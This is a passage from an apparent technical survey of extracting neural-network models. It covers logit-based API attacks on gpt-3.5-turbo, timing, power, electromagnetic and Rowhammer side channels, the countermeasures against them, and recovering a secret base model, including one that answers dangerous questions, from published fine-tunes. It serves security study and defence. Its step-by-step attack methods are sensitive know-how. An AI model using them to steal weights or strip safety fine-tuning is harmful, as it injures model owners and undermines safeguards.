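| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The team recovered the full matrix only for ada and babbage, with errors of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴ after finding the best G. They also found that both models use LayerNorm, one of the two common ways to rescale the hidden vector. LayerNorm confines the vectors to one fewer dimension, so the rank drops by one when you subtract the average answer from every answer.

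"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" estimates the cost of extracting the gpt-3.5-turbo matrices, but the researchers did not extract them, to keep those weights secure. The abstract's figure of under $2,000 applies to the "instruct" version, and the chat version would have cost about four times as much. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, and they later deleted all the data from the attack. They published the widths of the other three models because OpenAI had retired them by then.

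The paper's introduction also lists Google's PaLM 2 among the models vulnerable to this attack. Only OpenAI gave permission in advance, so there are no extraction results for PaLM 2. Google changed its interface after hearing about the attack, which suggests it took the threat seriously.

A language model's final output layer makes up a smaller share of the parameters in larger models, falling from about 2% in the smallest LLaMA model to 0.4% in the 65-billion-parameter one. An attacker can recover this layer's weights only up to an unknown linear transformation. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the attack in "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" yielded only the hidden dimension, which is the length of the vectors the model uses internally to represent each token.

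### The width of gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They nevertheless estimated the width at 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two. They suggested that corrupted outputs explained the difference, since 504 of them would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600.

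This may be right, but a model's width need not be a power of two. The width of babbage-002 is 1,536, and the LLaMA family includes widths of 5,120 and 6,656. A width of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fit the measurement without assuming that any answers were corrupted. The method found the exact widths of several Pythia models, from 512 to 1,024, but those tests showed a sharp drop at the correct width, and the gpt-3.5-turbo test did not.

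They also guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo uses about 7 billion parameters to produce each token, because known models with a width of 4,096 are about that size. They added that the total could be much higher if the model is a "mixture of experts", which runs only some of its parameters for each token. Each step in this argument depends on the one before, so the parameter count is much less certain than the singular values.

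### The last layer as a signature

Finlayson's team focused more on what customers could do with the same information. They call the set of all logit lists a model can produce its "image". In the example, the image is every set of four scores that obeys the two rules. Two models of the same size almost never have the same rules, so the image works as a signature.

Suppose a customer records in March that a model's scores for three words follow the rule roof = 2 × sofa − mat. If the model gives different scores for the same prompt in April but the rule still holds, the last layer is probably unchanged. The owner may have edited a hidden system prompt or retrained only other parts of the model. If the new scores fit roof = 3 × sofa − 2 × mat instead, the last layer has changed.

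The team tested this on saved versions of Pythia 70M from different points in its training. An output from the version saved at training step 120,000 fitted that version's image and no other, not even those of the versions saved just before and after it. An auditor could use the same test to catch a company that sells access to an open-weight model whose licence forbids this. A match would be strong evidence, but a mismatch wouldn't rule out a violation, because a little fine-tuning changes the signature.

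Finlayson and colleagues argue that the leak does more good than harm. Customers can check whether a provider has swapped the model they pay for without telling them, and providers can use the signature to prove which model is theirs. They think the harm to the provider is small, because knowing a model's width doesn't give a competitor the last layer or improve the competitor's own model. They conclude that providers don't need to change their interfaces.

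The argument about harm is fairly strong for the width but weaker for the image, which is the last layer up to G and therefore contains information about confidential weights. The benefit is also hard to get any other way, since a customer who can't measure the model has to trust the provider's version numbers.

### How providers changed their interfaces

Carlini and colleagues explain in a blog post that they had the basic idea for the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial interfaces. They warned the affected companies in December. Google changed its interface after a 90-day wait, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. To keep their models' details secret, both companies limited customers' ability to combine the logit bias with log probabilities. At OpenAI, the bias no longer affects the log probabilities that customers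 see. Anthropic had never offered the bias, so its models were never open to this attack.

The change makes extraction harder but not impossible, because a customer who can only set the bias can still search for the value at which the model's choice of token changes. Finlayson's team warn that this protection weakens once someone has the image. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, that person needs the scores of only about 4,096 tokens to calculate the rest. If each query returns the top five log probabilities, this cuts the number of queries needed for a complete set of scores from 20,000 to about 800.

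Removing the bias would stop the attack, but customers use it to block unwanted words and to keep answers in a required format. Carlini's team suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would cover some of those uses. They also suggest making the model look wider than it is. They added 256 extra columns to GPT-2 Small's last layer and gave them random numbers as input, so that the width inferred from its singular values was 1,024.

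Adding noise to the logits protects the weights better than it protects the width. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the estimated width was still 64 at every noise level he tried, up to noise about as large as the logits. Adding the same list of numbers to every answer works even less well, because it raises the rank of the collected answers by at most one. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) includes an experiment on Mistral-7B that replaced the logits with reordered random noise. The singular values still gave a signal at the model's width, presumably because the order of the noise carried information about the logits.

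### What a single score reveals

In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine what can still be recovered under the restrictions. They assume that the customer cannot set a logit bias and sees the log probability of only the token the model picked. They describe this level of access as typical of commercial interfaces in 2026, though some OpenAI models still offer more and GPT-6 Astra gives no log probabilities.

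Their method, NightVision, samples the same prompt repeatedly, since each repetition can reveal another token's score. Ordinary prompts don't work because the model keeps choosing the same few words. The team used strings of five random characters, such as emoji, Braille and Arabic letters, which spread the model's predictions over many tokens. They sampled each of 20,000 such prompts up to a million times. Then they discarded prompts and tokens until every remaining token had appeared under every remaining prompt, and examined the singular values of the resulting table of scores.

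In 2024, Carlini's team saw the values fall sharply at the true width, but here they decline smoothly. This is partly because of rounding and partly because the table covers only the tokens that appeared. Ellis and colleagues estimate the width by looking for a bend in the curve and rounding to a multiple of 128. If the table contains fewer tokens than the width, the method can give only a lower bound.

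They tested this way of estimating width on 32 open-weight models from the Qwen, Granite, Llama, OLMo and Hugging Face families, with 135 million to 30 billion parameters and widths from 576 to 4,096. The average error was 23%, which for a model with a width of 4,096 would mean an estimate of about 3,150 or 5,040. Four estimates were exactly right and 12 were within 10%, but the worst were off by 49% to 64%. The average error for mixture-of-experts models was 9%.

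NightVision also estimates the number of layers and parameters from the service's response times. Given the correct width, these estimates were off by about 53% on average for models with more than 3 billion parameters, and often by more than 100% for smaller ones. With NightVision's own estimates of the width, the average errors on the larger models were about 40% for the width, 25% for the number of layers and 65% for the parameter count.

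The largest runs used about 800 billion tokens, which would cost $800,000 at $1 per million tokens. Their 20 billion calls would take more than seven years at 5,000 requests a minute. Reaching an error of 30% or less cost between 12 and 190 times as much as the 2024 attack. Ellis and colleagues think that better prompts could reduce this cost.

The experiments did not include any commercial model. Frontier models may well be wider than 4,096, which would require larger tables and more sampling. The results show that some information still leaks despite the restrictions, but a provider worried about competitors probably loses little from such an imprecise and expensive estimate.

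Ellis and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Li that needs only text. It tests a model on obscure facts and estimates the model's size by comparing its score with those of open-weight models of known size, on the theory that storing more facts takes more parameters. This is cheaper, but the score must also depend on which facts were in the training data.

### Hearing the offset in the rounding

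The 2024 methods recovered the logits only up to a common offset, which the model's probabilities do not contain. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that a customer who can set the bias added to the logits can also recover this offset, using only the chosen tokens.

The trick relies on how computers round numbers. A machine that keeps three significant digits can tell 99.8 from 99.9, but it rounds 100.1 to 100. Adding a small bias therefore changes a score just below 100 but not one just above it. By checking whether a tiny bias changes the model's choice, a customer can work out where the original scores were. 32-bit floating-point numbers lose precision in the same way at every power of two.

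A customer can recover two logits exactly with at most 52 queries under three fairly strict assumptions: the service always picks the top token, its scores stay the same from one query to the next, and the customer knows the rough range of the scores. Chen and Gong tested the method on Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model, and it worked on all 128 inputs in each of three widely used programs for serving models.

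They then recovered the complete last layer of a small pretrained model, with 512 tokens and a width of 64, from token choices alone. The recovery was again up to an unknown G, with errors of at most about 10⁻⁶. The offsets account for only 64 of that layer's 32,768 numbers, so most of the information came from the already known bias method. A provider can hide the offset by subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias, but this doesn't hide the differences between logits.

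### Does the last layer open the way to the rest?

Carlini's team wrote that recovering the layer seemed to have no immediate practical consequences, but suggested that it might improve other attacks. Zhao and colleagues also expect partial recovery to help with targeted attacks, though they call complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. The clearest use so far is Finlayson's cheaper way to collect complete answers, which might help someone clone the model.

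The image can also show that certain words can never score higher than all the others. In the example, the rule roof = 2 × sofa − mat puts the score for "sofa" halfway between the scores for "mat" and "roof", so it can never be higher than both. A model that always picks the highest-scoring word would write "sofa" only if the three scores tied.

Recovering the last layer is arguably a first step toward recovering the layers underneath. Anyone who has W̃ can turn the logits for a prompt back into the hidden vector, up to G. This reveals the complete output of the layers underneath, much as the 2020 attack removed one layer to get at the next. For a model with a width of 4,096, that output is 4,096 fairly precise numbers for every prompt.

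The rank reveals the width only because the last layer is linear, and the layer below it isn't. In the blog post, Carlini and colleagues answer "Probably not" when asked whether the attack could extend to a whole model, because even one non-linear step breaks the attack.

Khilar argues that the obstacle is more basic, because many of the weights below the last layer have no effect on the answers. In his toy model, an attacker could change 1,792 of the 2,048 incoming weights in the layer below without altering any output. The proportion is this high because the toy was designed so that the inputs to the layer vary in only 8 of 64 directions. If they varied in all 64, none of the weights could be changed in this way. The hidden vectors at the end of GPT-2 Small vary in at least 757 of 768 directions, so at least the final layer has little of this freedom. Khilar's result shows that some deeper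 weights may be impossible to recover, but not how many there are in a real model.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) is about extracting feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token's vector separately. One of its targets comes from the first layer of Qwen3-0.6B. The extractor feeds numbers directly into the block and reads its output in 64-bit precision. A customer of a commercial model can do neither, because other layers lie between the customer and the block. The first stage of the extraction alone takes about 9.4 million queries.

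## What do timing, power and memory traces reveal?

The machine that runs a model must process all the numbers inside it, which customers who query the model never see. Processing them takes time, draws current, gives off a weak electromagnetic field and moves data in and out of memory. Someone who measures these effects learns about the intermediate steps of the computation, which no commercial interface shows. Cryptographers have used such side channels to read secret keys out of smart cards since the 1990s.

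### Why a computation leaks

A fully connected layer with 784 inputs and 128 neurons needs 100,352 multiplications. A layer with 256 neurons needs twice as many, so it takes about twice as long on the same chip and reads twice as many weights from memory. An observer can work out a layer's size from its running time or memory traffic without learning any of its weights.

Timing and memory traces mostly don't reveal the weights. Multiplying by 0.3 takes the same steps as multiplying by 0.7 and reads the same place in memory, but the two operations can draw slightly different amounts of power. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) explain in *CSI Neural Network* why this happens on a small processor. The wires that carry data around the chip return to all zeros before each instruction, so loading a number charges one wire for every 1 in its binary form. Loading 7 (00000111) therefore draws a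 little more current than loading 8 (00001000). The number of ones is called the Hamming weight. Some chips instead leak the Hamming distance, the number of bits that change when a new value replaces an old one.

Timing and memory traffic mainly reveal a model's architecture, while power and electromagnetic emissions can reveal both architecture and weights. Memory traffic can also help reveal weights on chips that don't store the zeros produced by inactive ReLU neurons. An observer can watch how much such a chip writes as the input changes and find where a neuron switches off, which gives a critical point. Batina and colleagues describe such an attack by Hua and colleagues, but note that it works only on chips with this feature.

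How much an attacker can measure depends on their access to the machine. Measuring power or electromagnetic emissions usually requires physical access, which an owner, thief or repair shop has. Watching a shared cache requires only running a program on the same machine, which another customer of a cloud provider might be able to do. Someone with only a network connection can measure little more than how long each answer takes, which NightVision used to roughly estimate the number of layers.

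Attackers get physical access most easily when a model runs on an "edge device", such as a camera or a car, instead of a distant server. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues say in *Leaking at the Edge* that this allows attacks that would not be feasible in a data centre. Their attack uses electromagnetic emissions to recover a user's input, which could be a medical image, rather than the model itself.

### Layer sizes from the cache

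A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data and instructions, and programs on one machine often share it. A program can detect whether another program has recently used a piece of shared code by timing its own access to that code, since cached code loads faster. This timing reveals which code ran and when, but not the numbers the code processed.

In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) used cache activity to recover layer dimensions. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and the usual software libraries split large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache and call the same routines for each block. The number of calls depends on the size of the matrices. If a library handles 100 rows at a time, three calls mean that the matrix has between 201 and 300 rows, and a short last call suggests that it is nearer 201. Each layer's output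 must also match the next layer's input, which rules out more combinations of dimensions.

In one attack on VGG image classifiers, side-channel traces reduced the number of possible architectures from more than 10³⁵ to 16. An attacker could train all 16 and keep the best one, but would still have none of the owner's weights.

The attacker needs to run a program on the same machine as the model, sharing its cache. In *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), the test machine was an ordinary Dell desktop with a four-core Intel processor, and the attack could not identify some details, such as the step size of a convolution. A cloud customer might share a server with the victim, but a provider can prevent this by giving each customer separate machines.

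### Memory traffic and a power cable

Traffic between a chip and its main memory can also reveal a model's architecture, even if an observer sees only which addresses the chip reads and writes, not the contents. The 784-128 layer reads 784 inputs and 100,352 weights and writes 128 outputs, so the amounts of data nearly reveal its size. If the next layer reads from the addresses where those outputs went, the observer also knows that the two layers are connected.

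*Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices* (2019), whose method became known as DeepSniffer, applied this idea to an ordinary Nvidia graphics card. It combined memory addresses with traffic on the PCIe bus, which connects the graphics card to the rest of the computer. It also borrowed from speech recognition, using the usual order of layers to help identify each one, much as a listener guesses a missed word from the words around it. The paper reports high accuracy, although Kurian and colleagues credit the attack with recovering only the types and order of the layers, not their detailed settings. The attacker has to tap the connections inside the computer, which normally requires physical access.

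Maia, Xiao and colleagues used less intrusive equipment to measure the magnetic field around a graphics card's power cable. Kurian and colleagues report that the measurements revealed the layout and activation functions of networks on four Nvidia cards, but detailed settings only for the convolutional layers. A visitor to an office could conceivably place a sensor near a cable, but a data centre restricts entry and has far more machines running at once.

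### Recovering the architecture from a commercial chip

Kurian and colleagues attacked the Edge TPU, a chip for running neural networks that Google uses in its Pixel phones and Coral developer boards. Google does not publish the chip's internal design. The team took the fan and heat sink off a Coral board and scanned the chip with an electromagnetic probe to find where the signal was strongest. They inferred from the signal that the chip runs at 500 MHz.

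Many earlier attacks could only identify a network from a set of possible architectures that the attacker knew in advance. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, describes one such attack on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Kurian and colleagues instead rebuild the network one layer at a time. For the first layer, they run all 5,530 possible settings on the chip and record the emissions from each. They keep the setting whose recording best matches part of the recording of the victim's network, then move to the second layer.

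The researchers tested the attack on 18 computer-vision models with 28 to 242 layers. On average it got 99.91% of the settings right, and it made no mistakes on 14 of the models. Its mistakes on the other four were small, such as giving one layer 963 neurons instead of 965. Each layer took about three hours, so the smallest model would take about three and a half days and the largest about a month.

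The 99.91% figure doesn't cover the connections between layers. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers, and the recording shows only one of the two sources. The team found a way to identify the other source when the outputs are added together, but it involves setting some of the victim's weights to zero. They did not show how an outsider would do that. The method doesn't work when the outputs are joined end to end. In the tests, the team assumed the attacker guesses the connections correctly.

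The attack does not recover weights, but it could be the first step towards recovering them. The attacker needs physical access to the device and the ability to run other models on it. A buyer of a developer board has both, but a locked consumer product may not let its owner load new models. NC State, where the researchers worked, says they reported the weakness to Google.

### Guessing a weight and checking the power

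To recover a weight from power measurements, an extractor guesses its value, predicts how the power would vary from one input to the next, and compares the prediction with the measurements. Cryptographers developed this method, called correlation power analysis, to recover cipher keys.

Suppose a chip multiplies a known input by a secret weight that is either 3, 5 or 7, and its power use rises with the number of ones in the product. The extractor sends in four inputs and records the power, in arbitrary units:

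| Input | Measured power | Ones if weight is 3 | Ones if weight is 5 | Ones if weight is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 17.8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 16.2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 13.9 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Correlation with measured power | | −0.47 | 0.996 | −0.58 |

With a weight of 5, for example, an input of 3 gives 15, which is 1111 in binary and has four ones. The correlation between two lists is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and around 0 if they are unrelated. Only a weight of 5 fits the measurements. The measurements include some noise, but it matters less as the number of inputs grows.

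A weight of 10 would fit as well as 5, because doubling a whole number only adds a zero to the end of its binary form. To tell them apart, the extractor has to look at another step, such as the running total after the chip adds the product to earlier ones.

The method tests each weight separately, which greatly reduces the number of comparisons. For 100 weights with 1,000 possible values each, the extractor makes 100,000 comparisons rather than 1,000¹⁰⁰. The method also needs no scores from the model, because it uses power measurements instead.

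### Batina's microcontrollers

In *CSI NN* (2019), the published version of the 2018 paper, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues used this method to recover whole networks from two microcontrollers, small chips of the kind found in household devices. They measured electromagnetic emissions instead of power, and opened the simpler chip's package to get a probe closer. The attacker sends inputs to the device and measures its emissions, without needing the training data or the architecture.

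They first identified the activation functions by how long the chip took to compute them:

| Activation function | Shortest time (µs) | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Tanh | 52 | 185 | 211 |
| Sigmoid | 152 | 189 | 222 |
| Softmax | 724 | 814 | 877 |

Tanh and sigmoid, two S-shaped functions, take about the same time on average, but their times vary differently with the input. The neurons are even easier to find, since each one produces a run of multiplications followed by an activation, and the team could count them on the screen. To find where one layer ends, they tested whether the next neuron's power consumption fitted better with the network's inputs or with the outputs of the neurons already recovered.

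For the weights, the attack tested values up to 5 in steps of 0.01, using 1,000 recordings. In one test the true weight was 0.89 and the attack returned 0.890625. An error this small hardly affects a network, although it would be a failure when recovering a cipher key.

One test of the whole method used a network with hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons, or about 6,000 weights. The original was right 60.9% of the time and the copy 60.87%. A second test used a larger digit classifier, with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each and about 279,000 weights. The original was right 98.16% of the time and the copy 98.15%, and the copy's weights were off by about 0.0025 on average.

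Later work disputes how complete the recovery was. Kurian and colleagues write that the attack does not extract biases and failed to recover weights from the 32-bit chip, whereas Batina and colleagues report recovering those weights with about twice as many measurements as on the simpler chip. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) write in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* that a 2022 study by Joud and colleagues also found problems with ReLUs, biases and errors that build up from one weight to the next.

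### Why weights are harder to read than keys

Lejla Batina also co-wrote *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, a November 2026 paper that questions how far correlation attacks can go. The researchers simulated the traces, which are recordings of a chip's power use while it runs the model, on a server with an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card rather than attacking the small Nvidia computers for robots and cameras that they had in mind as targets. The simulated attacker is unrealistically strong because it knows the architecture and sees every Hamming weight or Hamming distance without noise, so any remaining difficulty comes from the network itself.

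They compared three networks trained to recognise small colour photographs with AES, the standard cipher:

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | First round only | 16 bytes of key | Fewer than 10 |
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

The last column refers to recovering the exact key for AES, but only to getting a copy as accurate as the original for the networks. Even 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight of the smallest network exactly. The number of traces needed grows roughly exponentially with a network's depth but depends little on its number of weights, because the same traces are used for every weight.

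The paper gives two main reasons why a model's weights are harder to recover than a cipher's key. The values inside a cipher look random at every step, so a wrong guess about the key soon gives a wrong prediction of the chip's behaviour. A classifier turns thousands of different photographs of cats into the one answer "cat", so values vary less as they pass through it. If an input to a deep layer is 0 for nearly every photograph, an attacker can learn almost nothing from the chip's behaviour about the weight that multiplies it. Real photographs worked better than random pixels because they produce more variety in the deeper layers.

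The other reason is rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits, and the running total in a neuron is 812. Whether the next product is 0.31 or 0.32, the total stays 812, so measuring the total cannot distinguish the two weights. With the 16-bit numbers the paper assumes, a product disappears if the total is more than about 1,000 to 2,000 times larger. Changing a weight by the smallest possible amount left the second running total in a neuron unchanged for about half the inputs, and later totals unchanged for nearly all of them.

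The signs of weights can also be ambiguous. If every input to a neuron is positive or zero, reversing the signs of all its weights leaves the pattern of ones almost the same. In the small classifier, getting the signs wrong in the last layer made one class consistently wrong. An attacker with a few labelled photographs can notice this and flip the signs back.

Rounding also helps someone who only wants a working copy. A tiny error in one weight often disappears after a few more additions, and a ReLU turns a slightly wrong negative number into the same zero as the right one. This fits Batina's 2019 results, which showed copies with nearly the original accuracy but not the exact weights. Her targets were also shallower, used 32-bit numbers and did one multiplication at a time. The attack measured individual products, so adding them to a running total could not round them away.

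BarraCUDA, an attack that Batina and several co-authors published in 2025, recovered weights from an Nvidia graphics chip, but the network had random weights, which makes the result look less impressive. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* finds that such networks behave unlike trained ones. In its test, the values in a network with random weights became too large to represent as 16-bit numbers from the fourth layer onwards.

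Adding noise makes the attack much harder. The researchers raised the noise in their simulation until its results resembled BarraCUDA's, at a setting of 850. At a setting of 8, copying the small classifier took about 400,000 traces, and at 16 even 800,000 were too few. At 850, with 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered 33.9% of the first layer of a trained network exactly and 1.74% of the second. The figure of 850 is an indirect estimate, because the researchers could not calculate the noise from BarraCUDA's data, but it could be far too high and still be above 16.

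The paper argues that better probes and more traces alone won't be enough for correlation attacks on 16-bit arithmetic to recover a full modern network. The researchers say that models using whole numbers may be easier targets. They also doubt that their techniques would work on large language models, which have around a hundred layers. Recovering only the first few layers can still be useful, because keeping those layers and training the rest took much less data than training a whole network.

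### Measuring whether a neuron is on

Coqueret and colleagues avoid the rounding problem by measuring a chip's electromagnetic emissions only to find out whether a particular ReLU neuron is active. They then use the geometry of critical points to calculate its weights.

The neuron from an earlier example computes ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − 1). With x₂ at 0, the extractor raises x₁ and sees the neuron switch on at 1/3. With x₂ at 1, it switches on at 2/3. Raising x₂ by 1 moves the switching point by 1/3, so the weight on x₂ must be −1/3 times the weight on x₁. The extractor sees the switch directly in the traces and doesn't need the model's output, whereas attacks that use only labels have to find each critical point through its faint effect on the final answer. If the traces also show which pattern means "on", the extractor doesn't have to work out the neuron's sign separately.

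This splits the network into linear pieces that the extractor can solve separately, so it also works on layers that defeated earlier label-only attacks. The team copied a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters and a shortened version of MobileNetV1, a compact image classifier designed for phones. The second network ran on an STMicroelectronics microcontroller. The copies gave the same label as the originals 93.2% and 88.4% of the time, respectively. Matching labels alone don't prove that the weights are right, but the attacker had no training data and calculated the weights instead of training a copy. The originals also misclassified more than 95% of the adversarial examples made with the copies.

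The attacker has to know the model's architecture, choose its inputs and measure the device while it runs. The device's owner can choose the inputs and take the measurements, and might learn the architecture from another side channel. A remote customer can't use the method.

### Reading bits through memory faults

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) recovers parts of a model's weights without physical access to the machine, using a memory flaw called Rowhammer. Memory stores bits as electric charges arranged in rows, and repeatedly reading one row can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows until some bits flip. Hackers usually exploit this to corrupt data, but it can also leak data.

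Whether a vulnerable bit flips depends on the bits directly above and below it. A 0 flips most reliably when both neighbours are 1, and tends not to flip when they are 0. Attackers who control the middle row and get copies of the victim's data into the rows on either side can therefore infer the victim's bits by checking whether their own bits flip. They never change the victim's data, so the model keeps working normally.

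This recovers only some of the bits. VGG-11, stored at 8 bits per weight, has 1,056 million bits, so an attacker who got 90% of them would still be missing over 105 million. Rakin and colleagues use training to estimate the rest. If a weight is a whole number from 0 to 255 and the attacker has learned that its first three binary digits are 101, it must be between 160 and 191. The model is trained to label examples correctly, with a penalty for moving each weight away from the middle of its range, here 175.5.

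Copies of residual networks, the family that includes ResNet-18, correctly classified more than 90% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Adversarial examples made with a copy cut the victim's accuracy to 1% or 2%, about as low as examples made with the true weights did. In one test, knowing the first bit of each weight, which gives its sign, was enough to cut accuracy to 0.16%, so signs seem to matter a great deal for fooling a network.

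As with any partial extraction finished by training, the copy's accuracy doesn't show how many of its weights are correct. The method assumes the attacker knows the architecture and has up to 10% of the labelled training data, or similar data.

The attacker must be able to run an ordinary, unprivileged program on the same machine as the model, and the machine's memory chips must be vulnerable to Rowhammer. Another tenant on a shared cloud server could run such a program, as could someone who has planted malware on the server, but a customer who can only send queries could not.

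### Countermeasures

Keeping other people's programs off the server removes the access that the cache attack and DeepSteal depend on. It doesn't protect a model running on a device that the company has sold to the attacker.

*Constant-time code* takes the same time whatever numbers it handles. It would hide the timing differences between inputs that helped Batina tell tanh from sigmoid, but it can slow a model down a lot because every calculation has to take as long as the slowest. It also hides only timing, and Coqueret and colleagues used the differences that remained in electromagnetic emissions to attack a ReLU that was already constant-time. A related defense is to read memory in an order that doesn't depend on the data. Neither defense hides the architecture, because a wide layer still takes longer than a narrow one unless the owner pads every layer to the same size.

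*Masking* hides the values instead. The chip splits each weight into two random-looking parts and never handles the weight itself. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 256, so that 256 counts as 0, and the weight is 7. The chip picks a random number, say 200, and stores 200 and 63, which add up to 263, or 7 after wrapping. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, it multiplies each part separately, getting 88 and 189. These add up to 277, which wraps around to 21, or 3 × 7. Because the chip picks a new random number each time, the power used for either part reveals nothing about the weight.

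Masking the multiplications is easy but at least doubles the work. A ReLU is harder to mask because the chip must determine whether the total is negative without combining the two parts. Wrapping arithmetic also requires whole numbers, but large models usually use rounded decimals. Someone who measures both parts can still get around the masking by combining the measurements, although this takes many more traces. Masking also doesn't hide layer sizes.

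In 2018, Batina and colleagues knew of no publicly available neural network software with side-channel protection. *MaskedNet* (2019) describes itself as the first hardware for running neural networks that aims to protect against attacks using power measurements. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is about adding side-channel protection to Google's existing Edge TPU.

*Confidential computing* protects a model from other people with access to the server, including its administrator. The processor encrypts the memory that holds the model and keeps other programs out. It can also prove to the owner which software is running before the owner sends the key that unlocks the weights. Someone using Rowhammer to read encrypted memory would get scrambled bits. Encrypting traffic on the PCIe bus also stops a simpler attack that Rakin and colleagues mention, which recovers a whole model by reading that traffic.

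Encrypting the contents of memory doesn't by itself hide which addresses the chip uses or how long each layer takes, so an attacker may still be able to infer the architecture. The chip also has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply by them, and their values then affect its power use, as any other numbers would. Confidential computing is therefore a better defence against a curious cloud provider than against someone who has the chip in a lab.

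## What if only part of a model is secret?

Many models are only partly secret. A bank may train its own weights for a textbook architecture. Another company may fine-tune a freely available model on its own data, or publish its model's weights without saying how it trained them. It isn't useful to ask whether such a model as a whole is confidential, because some parts are and others aren't.

Asking about each item separately works better. Learning an item's true value counts as extraction if the owner withheld it and it is part of the model's architecture or parameters.

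One weakness of this approach is that a published item can reveal a withheld one, and the owner may not notice. Researchers have shown that a fine-tuned model can reveal which model it was fine-tuned from, and that weights can reveal a training setting.

### Public architecture, secret weights

The simplest mixed case is a model with a published architecture and secret weights, which most of the attacks in earlier sections assume. Recovering the weights is extraction in the full sense, but recovering the architecture doesn't count because it is already public.

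Whether an attack exposes a secret therefore depends on what the model's owner has already published. When Carlini's team found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, they learned something OpenAI had withheld. If they had attacked a model whose design was public, finding its width would have taught them nothing, but the last layer's weights would still have been secret.

### A secret fine-tune of a public base

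Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, usually on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps the result private, only the changes are secret.

Fine-tuning can change a model's weights very little. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) compared fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, with the original. In the layers that had changed, a typical weight had moved by about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is about as small as the errors in the last layers that Carlini's team recovered from open models. Someone could therefore download the base model and present it as a copy of a private fine-tune, with a similarly small error, without having learned anything secret. An error figure for a fine-tune is meaningful only when compared with the distance between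 the fine-tune and its base.

Many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which restricts the change to each table of weights:

W′ = W + B·A

W is the original table, W′ is the new one, and B and A are two thin tables that training adjusts. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

In principle, this should help an extractor solve for the changes, because there are fewer unknowns and a good idea of where to look. Suppose the base contains the neuron ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − 1), which switches on at x₁ = 0.333 when x₂ is 0. If fine-tuning raises the 3 to 3.1, the switching point moves to 0.323, so the extractor can search near the old one. For a language model, the extractor still faces the obstacles described earlier, such as having no fine control over the inputs.

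Most published attacks on private fine-tunes use the public base model to make a better clone. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) describes attacks on services built on BERT, Google's open language model. The attacker sent each service about as many queries as the service had training examples, then fine-tuned another copy of BERT on the answers. The clones had high accuracy, and starting from BERT worked better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

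*Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) tested extraction when the copy starts from random weights instead of weights pre-trained on ImageNet. The copy was much worse, even when it had the same architecture as the victim and learned from the victim's own training images. The researchers concluded that an attacker without pre-trained weights needs a much higher budget, and they likened extraction with those weights to ordinary fine-tuning.

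Unlike the clones described earlier, a clone made this way can have weights close to the victim's, because both models started from the same public base and neither moved far from it. *StolenLoRA* (2025) calls its attack on LoRA-adapted image models "LoRA extraction", but it too trains a copy on the victim's answers, using images from an image generator. As a defence, it suggests deploying several different LoRA versions of a model, so that the answers don't all come from the same one.

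The base can also help someone who wants the company's training examples. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) considers an attacker who knows either the instruction or the response in each training pair and tries to recover the other. The attacker needs a language model to use as the base, and the attack works better with the real one. Success would be training-data extraction, since the secret here is the data.

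### Published fine-tunes of a secret base

In the reverse arrangement, a developer withholds its original model and publishes several fine-tuned versions, perhaps because the original would answer dangerous questions that the fine-tuned versions refuse. Horwitz and his co-authors showed that someone can recover the original from the published versions.

A single fine-tune isn't enough, because nobody can tell from W′ which part is W and which part is B·A. Suppose a layer of the secret base has these weights:

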